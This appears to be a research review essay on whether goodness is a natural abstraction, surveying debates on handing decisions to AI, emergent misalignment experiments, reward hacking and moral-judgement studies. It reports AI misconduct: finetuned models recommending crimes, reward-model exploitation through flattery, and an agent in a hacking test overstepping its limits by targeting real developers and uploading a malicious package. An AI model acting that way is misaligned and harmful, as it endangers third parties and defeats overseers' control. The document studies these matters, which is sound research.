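In the *Dialogue*, davidad argues that goodness is a natural abstraction and that leading language models learned it between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, though he doesn't think they act on it reliably. He compares morality to integration in mathematics, which rests on one simple concept but needs many methods in practice. People could find the area of a circle many centuries before anyone formally defined an integral, and aliens would probably have discovered mostly the same methods.

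Alfour replies that if morality were like integration, we would have a standard definition, recognised tools and whole classes of solved problems. When davidad suggests the rule of law and the rights to life and property as partial solutions, Alfour objects that they need so many qualifications that we evidently don't understand them. This is fair, but the same objection would have applied to integration in the centuries before mathematicians defined it. The analogy makes it conceivable that goodness is natural, but isn't much evidence that it is. It should be more informative to see whether much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas has cleared up by 2032, as davidad expects.

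He also says that his conversations with language models partly restored his confidence. Alfour doubts that such conversations are good evidence, because anyone who spends hundreds of hours with a system will adapt to its way of thinking. The models also learned from human writing, so their agreement with people is weak evidence that goodness is natural.

On another view, ideas of goodness converge only among creatures like us. A commenter on *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* traces human moral instincts to our evolution as intelligent primates who live and cooperate in large groups, mostly with non-relatives. Human cultures would then share an idea of goodness that intelligent insects with queens and workers might lack. *Abstractions are not Natural* similarly attributes the convergence of concepts in general almost entirely to similarities between the systems that use them.

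Even if this is right, a model could still contain the human concept. Intelligent insects who studied the Earth would have to predict people, and a variable for what people call good would help them do it, though they might not want such things themselves. One defender of natural abstractions thinks goodness may be natural in this limited sense, for any mind that has to predict humans, but guesses that very different agents would not otherwise converge on it. A model could therefore contain our concept of goodness even if it would not arrive at that concept on its own or be motivated by it.

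There could also be several reasonable versions of goodness that no amount of reflection would reconcile. Two people can agree that a good meal is better than a bad one, even if one means apple pie and the other means fish. A cook couldn't tell from their agreement what to make. If both would be content with either meal and only want to avoid spoiled food, their agreement may be enough for a compromise. Such agreement is less helpful when the versions of goodness are far apart. A person and a flatworm might both prefer the other's ideal world to a poisoned planet, but the person would hardly be satisfied with the flatworm's ideal.

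People's current agreement about many moral questions doesn't rule out pluralism, because they share a biology and much of their history, which could explain the agreement. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* rejects both current agreement and past moral progress as grounds for optimism about convergence. Convergence in the paper's sense is demanding, since people would have to be motivated to do whatever is best, not just the particular things they currently believe are best.

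### Handing decisions to AI systems

Which of these possibilities is true affects how much people should let AI systems decide. In *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, Kulveit considers Claude Opus 3, whose behaviour has led some people to think that a model can learn a general idea of good from training. If that idea is natural, a handover to AI systems is more likely to go well. Keeping control would also be risky, because people might retrain good systems to serve narrower interests.

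If models have converged on our idea of good only because of their particular data and training, a handover is much more dangerous. Their idea and ours could agree in nearly every case anyone has tried and still differ once important decisions depend on them. Kulveit is wary of adding more reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding results, because strong optimisation could exploit the differences. He also has less hope for plans in which a model reflects on its values or helps to train its successors. He doesn't know which situation we are in, and worries that a merely convergent idea of good could easily be mistaken for a natural one.

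*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) argues for handing most high-stakes decisions to AI systems once they are aligned, coherent and well tested. Bentham's Bulldog thinks these systems should take moral arguments seriously and sometimes change their priorities as a result, and considers this much better than locking in current values. If goodness is natural, this openness gives a system a way to correct its mistakes. If goodness is only convergent, the same openness could lead a system away from human values by steps that each seem reasonable to it. Tests before the handover might not distinguish the two cases, since the systems would do most of their reflecting afterwards.

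In the *Dialogue*, davidad favours letting AI capabilities keep growing because he thinks a superintelligence that embodies goodness is now likely enough to justify the risk. But he agrees with Alfour that humanity should not give up its agency, and he wants some people to stay uninfluenced by language models so that they can judge the models' ideas of good. Alfour worries that we still have a lot to learn about what is good, and that we would lose much of the evidence if we stopped making decisions ourselves. If goodness is plural, people have a further reason to stay involved. Handing decisions to an AI would favour some reasonable values over others, and even a system that understood all of them perfectly could not discover from the facts alone which ones it should favour.

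## What language models show about learned moral concepts

Researchers who trained a language model to misbehave in one narrow way discovered by accident that it then misbehaved in many other ways. This is some of the most direct evidence on whether models contain a general idea of good and bad conduct.

### Narrow training, broad misconduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) took OpenAI's safety-trained GPT-4o and trained it further on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code. The retrained model also praised dictators and recommended crimes when asked about things unrelated to programming. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, gives the original rates of such answers as 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 fixed in advance.

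In a control experiment, the user asked for the same vulnerable code for a security course. The broad misalignment largely disappeared, which suggests that the model had responded to what the code implied about the assistant's intentions. But the educational framing may not prevent misalignment in every model. When Nadaf trained a 14-billion-parameter model on each dataset, it gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time after the insecure code and 4.5% to 8.0% of the time after the educational version.

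Emergent misalignment doesn't require training on code. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on wrong answers about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, a model asked for quick ways to make money suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. Training on correct answers about the same subjects didn't cause this. A version of GPT-4o without safety training also became broadly misaligned when trained on wrong answers, so the cause can't just be that retraining erases learned refusals.

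Wang and colleagues got the same result with reinforcement learning, where the model received only a score for each answer and had no bad examples to imitate. They infer that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. The change was also easy to reverse, since training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the share of misaligned answers from the model trained on insecure code to 0.1%.

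### What changes inside the model

Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to separate GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features, then looked for those that became more active after retraining and also affected behaviour. The most influential one responded strongly to speech by morally questionable characters, so they named it the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the retrained models.

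In 2025, Soligo, Turner and colleagues looked for a direction in a model's activity that separates misaligned answers from aligned ones. They found that models retrained on different kinds of bad advice had similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation.

Nadaf found signs that the shared structure exists before any bad training. He gave an unmodified model identical answers, attributed once to a reckless speaker and once to a careful one, and recorded how its activity differed. The differences overlapped across four subjects, including code, about 657 times as much as random ones would. Blocking this part of the model's activity during retraining reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking a random part of the same size changed nothing. Adding it to the unmodified model produced up to 45.4% misaligned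 answers. However, the block also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so it did not separate general misalignment from that behaviour.

*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents the most serious challenge to a single good–bad direction. It extends the comparison to more kinds of training data.

| Training data compared | Model | Average cosine similarity |
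|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice and risky financial advice | Olmo | 0.77 |
| Bad medical advice and unpopular tastes | Qwen | 0.80 |
| Bad medical advice and the same advice written as code | Qwen | 0.46 |
| Bad medical advice and insecure code | Olmo | −0.04 |

Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice raised its misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the model's own direction lowered them to 1.3%. The retrained model's answers also tended to be less harmful on questions that were further from the training data in the original model's representations. Models that were instead told to act evil showed no consistent pattern of this kind, so retraining does more than switch on an evil character.

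These results don't rule out a shared concept. Nadaf varied only the description of the speaker, while a direction taken from a retrained model may include anything else that training changed, such as a tendency to write code. But the concept probably isn't strictly moral. Training on the unpopular tastes, which included a harmless fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, gave almost the same direction as training on dangerous medical advice. The direction might represent answers that people dislike, or it might partly reflect the conversational format the two datasets share.

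### Why the general lesson may be easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard* (2026), Soligo, Turner and colleagues found that a model trained only on bad medical advice can learn a general solution, behaving badly across many topics, much more easily than a narrow one, giving bad advice only about medicine. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues explain in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that this result rests on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, the general solution achieves more with a smaller change to the network, and it holds up better when that change is disturbed.

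Simplicity bias would predict this if the model already has a variable for bad conduct. Suppose "give bad answers" takes 20 bits to specify, and adding "but only about medicine" takes another 15. If every training example is bad medical advice, both rules fit the data equally well, and the general rule is 15 bits shorter. More bad medical advice would not change this, but good answers about other subjects would, because the narrower rule would then fit the data better by enough to justify the extra 15 bits.

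If the model instead had unrelated variables for bad medicine, bad code and cruelty, the general rule would have to list them all, and the narrow rule would be shorter. Training favors the general rule, which is therefore evidence that the model has a reusable concept of bad conduct. This is also unusually direct evidence of simplicity bias, because both rules fit the same training data and researchers can compare them in a large network.

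Zhang and colleagues tried to steer training towards a narrower solution by varying the learning rate schedule. No schedule produced a clearly better-behaved model with the same or lower training loss. They tested only one model and one dataset, and the schedules may all have led to similar solutions.

### Villains in the training text

How simple a concept is for a model depends on what the model has already learned, and language models are trained on many stories about villains. A model that predicts stories can save bits by representing villains as a type, because a character who poisons someone is also more likely to lie. Training on bad medical advice could then bring out other villainous behavior, even if the model had no deeper concept of what makes conduct bad.

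*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) supports this explanation. The researchers retrained four open models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and 17% to 35% of the models' answers were then misaligned. After training on good advice about the same subjects, at most 0.5% were. Strengthening a single feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, while strengthening randomly chosen features in the other models had almost no effect. When the researchers searched a million web documents for text that activated the influential features, they found recurring stories about villains and domination.

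Training on those documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did. One likely reason is that a story about a villain doesn't imply that the assistant is one. The result also fits Li and colleagues' finding that changing the format of training data, from advice to code or from code to advice, reduced misalignment by about half on average when the content stayed the same.

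*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested the influence of earlier training more directly, using small models and artificial tasks. The effects of narrow bad training spread further when the model had seen more of the bad behaviour during its original training, but only on a hard task. Earlier exposure made little difference on an easy one.

Another possible cause is that any further training makes a model forget some of its safety training. Zhang and colleagues trained models on human answers to chemistry questions. Even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though the most downvoted caused more. Forgetting may contribute to the effect, but it can't easily explain why training on good advice was harmless in the experiments by Wang and colleagues and by Vetter and colleagues.

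The villain explanation is compatible with compression, since stereotypes are compact summaries. But it makes emergent misalignment weaker evidence that goodness is a natural abstraction. A model could learn from human text that bad traits go together without being able to tell what is good in cases that stories don't cover.

### How well do moral judgements match?

Models also distinguish between kinds of moral concern. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) studied 14 models using a psychological theory that divides morality into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. They used short moral scenarios to find a direction in each model's activity for each concern, then tested the directions on Reddit posts that people had labelled. All five directions worked on these posts in all seven models that had learned only to predict text. Later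 training changed how clearly the models separated the concerns but did not create the distinctions.

Strengthening or weakening a direction usually changed the model's answers to a moral questionnaire as expected, so the directions affect behaviour. But Yu and colleagues go too far in calling the models' moral concepts isomorphic to human judgement. Even at the best layer, a direction was only guaranteed to rank a relevant post above an irrelevant one more than 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

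Language models' agreement with people's moral judgements also varies by language. In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models against people's judgements in six languages. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the average was 0.75 in English, 0.63 in Spanish, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.57 in Russian, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Translation can't explain these differences, because the dilemmas and judgements were collected separately in each language. The models may understand some languages less well.

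The models' reasoning differed less across languages than their verdicts did. In the best-performing model's explanations, weighing consequences was the most common approach in every language except Hindi, where appealing to duty was more common. Farid and colleagues conclude that models mostly apply one shared set of moral ideas rather than adopting each community's norms. This is some evidence for a reusable moral concept, but the concept seems to match English speakers' judgements best.

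High agreement on familiar cases can hide serious errors. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) took 30 short scenarios on which models and people agreed almost perfectly, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.99. They then changed a few words in each to alter its meaning. In one, a man cut off an elder's beard "to shave him" instead of "to shame him". On a scale from −4 to 4, people's average rating rose from −2.94 to 0.48, while GPT-4o-mini's barely moved, from −3.90 to −3.82. Across the reworded scenarios, correlations between models and people fell to between 0.46 and 0.64.

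The models in that study are old, and some of their mistakes look like careless reading. Newer models may well notice the changes. Still, the pattern fits earlier findings, reviewed in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), that models agree with people in clear cases but less reliably in complicated or unfamiliar ones.

A model can also reach the same verdict as people for different reasons. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (Wu and Dreher, 2026) compares ratings from five models with human ratings that Brotzeller and colleagues had already collected. The ratings concern a doctor who finds fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it. The table shows how much the ratings changed, on a six-point scale, when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent.

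| What they rated | Change among people | Change among the five models |
|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +0.62 to +2.61 |
| Acting from duty | +2.55 | +0.62 to +4.95 |
| Wanting to help others | −0.01 | +0.65 to +3.52 |
| Wanting to harm a colleague | +0.66 | −0.38 to +0.49 |

People thought better of a doctor who reported the fraud but also suspected some hostility towards the colleague. Every model rated the doctor as kinder than people did, and most rated the doctor as less hostile. This is only one scenario, but it shows that models and people can reach the same verdict using different concepts, just as vision networks and people chose the same odd one out for different reasons. Such differences matter more when someone uses the model's concept to judge new cases, where duty and kindness may conflict.

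### What happens when training pushes on approval

Checking whether a learned concept matches people's judgements is a weaker test than checking whether it stays accurate under a search for whatever it scores highest. Developers already run such searches when they train a language model with a reward model, a network that learns to predict which answers people will prefer. The language model learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model may be accurate on ordinary answers but wrong about unusual ones, much as image classifiers can be fooled by faint patterns.

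*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how this can go wrong with an example of three possible answers. The following version uses invented quality scores. When asked for comments on a short story, a model gives useful criticism 49% of the time (true quality 0.9), vague remarks 49% of the time (0.5) and lavish flattery 2% of the time (0.4). The reward model gives 60% weight to true quality and 40% to how pleasant the answer is to read, which is 0.1 for the criticism and the vague remarks and 1 for the flattery. The useful criticism therefore scores 0.58, the vague remarks 0.34 and the flattery 0.64.

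If the developers generate several answers and keep the one with the highest score, the averages are:

| Answers generated | Average reward score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.63 | 0.47 |

A little selection helps because it replaces vague remarks with useful criticism. With more selection, flattery nearly always appears and is selected. The reward score keeps rising, but the true quality falls below its level with no selection.

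Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same rise and fall in a 2023 experiment with real reward models. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that they measured "true" quality with another reward model that stood in for people. The experiment is good evidence that a learned copy of a standard can fail under optimization pressure, but it doesn't show exactly when people would notice the decline.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that quality can also decline when developers train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. The decline sometimes starts before the model has gone through the data once. Typical symptoms are long-winded answers, flattery and invented reasoning. When developers do use a reward model, collecting new human judgements and retraining it slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before.

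An imperfect score does not always lead to failure. If a reward model rated every answer 0.1 too high, the best answer would still score highest, however many the developers generated. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) makes this point and cites a 2025 finding by Khalaf and colleagues that, with more optimisation, quality can rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall at once, or fall and then recover. The result depends on whether the errors raise the scores of answers that the search can find. The paper also describes a case in which optimising a prompt raised a score for the model's stated reasons from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had learned to copy the expected wording but had become no more precise at finding defects.

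These experiments test learned approval, which is easier to measure than what people would value on reflection. The steering experiments come closest to testing a model's internal moral concepts, but they use only moderate pressure. Wang and colleagues and Vetter and colleagues limited the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers became incoherent. Their results show that the features influence conduct within that range, but not that the most extreme value of a "good conduct" feature would correspond to excellent conduct.

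### Having a concept and acting on it

A model may also have an accurate concept of harm and not act on it. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could hack. The agents had access to the open internet and some safety filters were off, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. In 122 attempts at two challenges, AISI found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet, according to a technical paper that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software the target relies on. It created an account on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and lobbied the maintainer of an open-source project. AISI knows of no resulting harm.

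One explanation is that the model misunderstood its situation. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the model decided that GitHub was probably real. Yet the model seems to have treated the developers as part of the test. If so, it might have recognised that attacking strangers was wrong without realising that it was attacking them.

AISI is unsure how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, and misunderstanding may only partly explain its behaviour. When Anthropic investigated related incidents of its own, it found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet, and was sometimes willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic was most concerned about a case in which Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which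 programmers install most Python software.

A model that misreads its situation may be applying a sound concept of harm to the wrong facts. But if a model accepts harm in order to finish a task, even a perfect concept of harm would not be enough to stop it.

The steering experiments show that a model's features for moral concepts can change what it does. But when the model is an agent with a task to complete, other influences on its behavior may be stronger.
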